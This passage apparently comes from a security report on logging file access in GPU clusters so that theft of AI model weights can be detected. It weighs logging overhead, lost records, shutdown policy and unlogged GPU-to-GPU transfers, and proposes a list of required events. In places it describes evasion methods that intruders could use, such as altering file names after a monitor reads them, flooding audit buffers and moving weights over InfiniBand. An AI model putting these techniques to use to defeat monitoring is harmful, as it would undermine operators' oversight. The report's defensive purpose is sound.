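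Either method will miss a checkpoint that a researcher saves somewhere else. Copying a checkpoint to a home directory leaves a record that someone read the original, but later reads of the copy are not recorded. An assessor who accepts selective logging should therefore ask how the operator searches for stray copies, a search RAND already expects at SL2.

The operator also has to turn the logging on. Lustre administrators must enable changelogs and register each program that reads them, according to *Distributed Lustre activity tracking* (2015). File auditing is also off by default in WEKA, another file system used on clusters, according to its manual, *Audit and forwarding management*. A site that has never changed these settings may have no server-side record of who opened its checkpoints.

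### Measured costs of logging

There seem to be no published measurements of audit overhead on GPU nodes. The closest evidence is Buisson's study, which used one Lustre metadata server and up to 32 client machines. In a later mailing-list message, *Feedback on RobinHood*, Buisson (2023) summarised the results for a single client with every type of event recorded. Metadata performance fell by 15% for creating and reading files and by 5% for removing them. These figures cover operations such as opening a file, not the speed of data transfer once it is open. Buisson cautioned that the figures were five years old and that recording fewer types of event might reduce the slowdown.

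With all 32 clients running, the metadata server was saturated and the changelog became the bottleneck. Buisson suggested moving the changelog to a separate device or keeping it in memory, though in memory a crash would erase it. The example cluster has 1,000 compute nodes, so an operator who tried to log every time training data was opened could hit the same bottleneck. Checkpoints are much less of a problem, because even if all 8,000 GPUs wrote their files at once, they would produce only about 24,000 entries, or 3 megabytes.

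Other studies used ordinary Linux machines, and their results vary widely. *APTSHIELD* (2021), a paper on detecting intruders, ran a general benchmark on an eight-core server with and without auditd, the standard Linux audit program. Auditd lowered the score by about 0.3%. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) used eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, to record 50,000 network connections, new files or new processes on a 24-core server. Basic recording added 1–2% to processor time for connections and processes and 7–9% for files. Also recording whether each operation succeeded increased the overhead of most methods, to as much as 13% for files.

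Houssel and colleagues also tested complete monitoring systems in virtual machines and counted how many events each one missed. The best, eAudit, added 12% to the running time of the file test and lost no events. SPADE, which relies on auditd, added 13.4% to the running time of the process test and lost 91% to 99% of its records across the tests. The tests create events as fast as possible, so a training node should lose far fewer records. But an operator who measures only speed could choose a system that drops most of its records.

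Dropping records can make logging look faster. *Ellipsis* (2022) timed a very simple request to the Linux kernel over 1,000 runs. Auditing added up to almost 100 microseconds when the record was saved, but no more than 20 microseconds when the buffer was full and the record was lost. An operator should therefore generate a known number of events and check that the collector receives the same number.

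At 100 microseconds per operation, a compute node in the example cluster that opens 800 training files a second would spend up to 80 milliseconds of each second on auditing, or 8% of one processor core. GPU nodes usually have dozens of cores, so this should be tolerable. Auditing the node's eight checkpoint writes an hour would take less than a millisecond in total. These estimates are rough because opening a file on a parallel file system is more complicated than the operation in the test.

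Logging could still cause harmful delays even if its average overhead is low. Prout and colleagues warn that a few extra milliseconds in a direct transfer between nodes can significantly slow a job that runs across many of them. In training, the GPUs often have to wait for the slowest one, so a delay on one node of a 1,000-node job can hold up the other 999. An operator should test logging on a real training job before deciding that it is too slow or safe to use everywhere.

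Selecting events early reduces overhead. In one test by Houssel and colleagues, recording only the processes of a chosen container added 0.45% overhead, while recording everything and filtering afterwards added 1.66%. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) reports a net performance gain from discarding redundant records in the kernel, before the system signs and stores them. These results are a good reason to select events on the machine that produces them rather than at the SIEM.

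### Delivering records from a node without a disk

A diskless compute node can hold its logs only in memory while the central collector is down, whereas an ordinary server can write them to a local disk and send them later. Guo and colleagues single out diskless nodes in the draft overlay as a reason to respond quickly when logging fails.

How long a node can buffer its logs depends on what it records. If the cluster's 5 terabytes of logs a day came evenly from all 1,200 machines, each machine would produce about 4.2 gigabytes a day. A 4-gigabyte buffer, a small part of a GPU node's memory, would last about 23 hours. Recording every time the node opens training data would add another 1.4 gigabytes an hour and fill an empty buffer in less than three hours. The node's checkpoint records alone would take up about 4 kilobytes an hour.

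A collector outage of a few hours is manageable, but a node that restarts during the outage loses everything in its buffer. Nodes crash and restart during long training runs, and an intruder with administrator rights could restart one deliberately. Sending records to two collectors would help when one is down. For checkpoints, it is better to keep the main record on the storage servers, which have disks.

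The Lustre wiki's *Architecture Changelogs* includes a design requirement that the metadata server keep each changelog entry until the program reading it confirms that it has finished. A collector could therefore be down for a day without losing checkpoint records, as long as the changelog has room to grow. On the earlier assumptions, a day of checkpoint writes needs 72 megabytes of changelog space, while a day of training data opens needs 17 terabytes and could fill the metadata server's storage.

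BeeGFS, by contrast, discards any event its server can't deliver and increases a counter, according to its *Filesystem Modification Events*. The operator learns how many records are missing but not which ones. An assessor who finds this setup should ask for a receiving program that runs beside the metadata server and saves events to disk immediately.

A flood of events can also cause audit records to be lost. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) examines what happens when one process generates a huge number of events. It found that auditing normally added less than 2% overhead on average, but that the overhead of Sysdig, a common monitoring tool, rose when such a process was running. On a cluster, a badly written data loader could have this effect on every node at once. An intruder could also flood a buffer on purpose before opening a checkpoint. A separate buffer for checkpoint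 records would protect them in both cases.

#### Whether to stop the training run

AU-5 allows an organization to respond to a logging failure by shutting the system down. This makes some sense for a database that should never process an unrecorded transaction, but it would be expensive on the example cluster. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, 8,000 idle GPUs would cost $16,000 an hour, and the job could also lose up to an hour of work since its last checkpoint. Stopping only the affected nodes would not help much, because the rest of the job usually can't continue without them. A shutdown rule would also let an attacker interrupt training just by disabling the log collector.

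Military configuration rules already make exceptions to shutting down when auditing fails. ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur*, a collection of these rules, includes some that require products to stop unless availability matters more. Others require products to switch to a second system. An operator could use the same availability argument to keep a training run going.

A good compromise would be to let the training job continue but stop data from leaving the cluster. If checkpoint logging fails, the operator could close the data transfer nodes and block new logins until logging recovers. The job would keep writing checkpoints inside the cluster, and a thief would find it much harder to move one out. AU-5 lets an organisation choose its own additional actions, so an assessor could accept this without waiving the control. The assessor should disconnect a log collector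 during a test job, restart one node, and see which records survive.

### Transfers the operating system does not see

Operating systems record the requests that programs make to the kernel. In a direct transfer between GPU nodes, the kernel helps set up the connection but does not handle the data.

| Transfer | What the operating system can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| From storage to a program by the ordinary route | The opening of the file and, with suitable rules, each read | Little |
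| From storage directly into GPU memory | The opening of the file | Possibly the individual reads |
| Between GPUs in one node | The start of the program | The transfer |
| Between nodes, after an ordinary TCP connection sets it up | The TCP connection | The direct transfer that follows |
| Between nodes, with InfiniBand's own connection manager | At most, that a program opened the network device | The transfer and probably its destination |

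The direct route from storage is the least worrying, because the program still has to open the checkpoint first. The last two rows are harder to deal with. Lincoln Laboratory uses a firewall that normally allows a new connection only if the programs at both ends have the same owner. Prout and colleagues say that this indirectly controls most direct transfers, since most software sets them up over TCP. The firewall does not cover programs that use InfiniBand's own connection manager.

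Suppose an intruder takes over a node during training and sends the live weights from its GPUs to a second node this way. Neither node would have an ordinary record of the transfer. But the intruder still needs to get the weights out of the cluster, either through the access zone or on a physical drive. The operator can record the destination and volume of every outbound session, which should reveal a transfer of 1.4 terabytes. Guo and colleagues suggest inspecting a copy of the access zone's traffic to avoid slowing it. The intruder could also save the weights on the second node's file system and wait, so the operator should scan regularly for very large files in unexpected places.

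Better tools may narrow the gap. Dilger describes lnetdump, a packet analyser for Lustre's network traffic that works on InfiniBand as well as ordinary networks and is fast enough for live monitoring. It could show how much data a node read from storage, but not the traffic between GPUs, which does not pass through Lustre.

Lustre is also gaining a feature that will let a compute node cache files on its own fast disk. Later reads from that cache would put little or no traffic on the storage network for lnetdump to detect, which could remove some evidence. An operator could prevent this by excluding checkpoints from the cache.

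#### Weights left in GPU memory

A thief may be able to get some of a model's weights without transferring or opening a file. GPUs do not clear their memory between jobs, so the next user could read part of the previous job's weights there. After each job, Lincoln Laboratory runs a script that clears the GPUs using steps supplied by the manufacturer. The script prevents this kind of theft but would not detect an attempt. The scheduler can record whether the script succeeded, and an assessor can check that record.

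#### When a record is false

A log of every file opening at the kernel can still record the wrong file name. Houssel and colleagues describe an attack in which a program requests one file, waits for the monitor to record the name, and changes the name before the kernel uses it, so the log shows a harmless file instead of the one opened. They found that 69% of the system calls in a recent version of Linux take at least one argument that a program could change in this way, including 96 calls that involve a file name or file handle.

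Monitors that run after the kernel has made its own copy of the file name are much harder to fool. Metadata server records are also much harder to fool because they log the file that the node requested. An assessor should give less weight to a monitor that records only what programs request on the compute node.

### Whether clusters need their own list of events

The national laboratories provide the best evidence that ordinary controls are enough once adapted. Livermore worked with the Defense Information Systems Agency to write a security configuration guide for TOSS, the operating system on its clusters. They based it on the guide for Red Hat Enterprise Linux, and the changes Lee lists are fairly small. For example, the TOSS guide allows a user 256 simultaneous sessions instead of 10. It also drops the requirement for an explicit list of approved software, because users of these machines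 write their own programs.

Lee's talk also suggests that a laboratory can search the logs of large clusters quickly. In one example involving a problem with auditd, searching one day of logs took 1.25 seconds and searching about ten weeks took 42 seconds.

Los Alamos National Laboratory has integrated its tools more closely. *Managing HPC Security at LANL using Splunk and Nessus* (Shrader, 2024) describes a system that combines operating system logs, Slurm job records, firewall logs and vulnerability scans. Staff who already monitor the machines around the clock also see the security alerts, which frees the security team for other work. When a machine fails an automated check against SP 800-53, an administrator can explain why, and a security administrator reviews the explanation. This process is a practical way to manage compensating controls on a large cluster.

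These examples are good evidence that federal logging rules can be applied to clusters. Los Alamos collects job records without a mandate that names Slurm, and the draft overlay lets operators reduce duplicate events where the risk is tolerable.

But a laboratory can do all of this well and still miss the theft of a checkpoint. The alerts Shrader lists cover illegal attempts to gain privileges, failed logins at the gateway or to a cluster, and logins by invalid users. A researcher who copied a checkpoint using a valid account would trigger none of them. Los Alamos may have other alerts, and it did not design its system around model weights. A developer that copied this approach would still need to add a way to detect the copying of weights.

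The draft overlay does not make up for this. It gives storage and compute nodes a lower logging priority than the management and access zones, which is sensible for their bulk logs but not for checkpoint records, which take up only 96 megabytes a day. The draft referred operators to M-21-31 for more detail. NIST released the final overlay on 4 May 2026, according to its *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* page, and OMB rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May.

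A short required list could fill the gap:

| Event | Where to record it | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Every opening, creation, renaming and deletion of a checkpoint, including by the training job | Metadata servers | Theft by someone with ordinary permission |
| The start and end of every job, with the person who submitted it and the nodes it used | Scheduler | Shared accounts and false user numbers |
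| Every machine that connects to the file system | Storage servers | Rogue machines |
| Every session that leaves the cluster, with its destination and volume | Access zone | Direct transfers inside the cluster |
| Every interruption in logging and the number of records lost | Collectors and the machines that send to them | Outages, restarts and floods |
| Every failure to clear a GPU after a job | Scheduler | Weights left in memory |

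Most of these records would be small. Even if users ran 100,000 jobs a day and the scheduler wrote a 500-byte record at the start and end of each, it would produce only 100 megabytes a day. The cost would come mainly from setting up the logging and investigating alerts.

The main argument against a list is that it would become outdated, as M-21-31's did. Operators might also treat it as a maximum, much as cloud providers treated FedRAMP's assigned values. File systems differ in what they can record, so a site might be unable to comply without replacing expensive storage. Some sites would gain little from the list, such as a climate centre that works with public data and has no checkpoints that warrant this much attention.

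A list of six events is much easier to maintain than the dozens in M-21-31, and it could apply only to clusters that hold valuable weights. NIST could add the list to the overlay as a suggested value for AU-2 and let operators use compensating controls where their equipment can't meet the requirement. The ordinary controls already seem adequate for login and management servers. For checkpoints, a required list is clearly better than letting each operator choose, because the records take few resources to keep and an operator who leaves them out can still pass an assessment.
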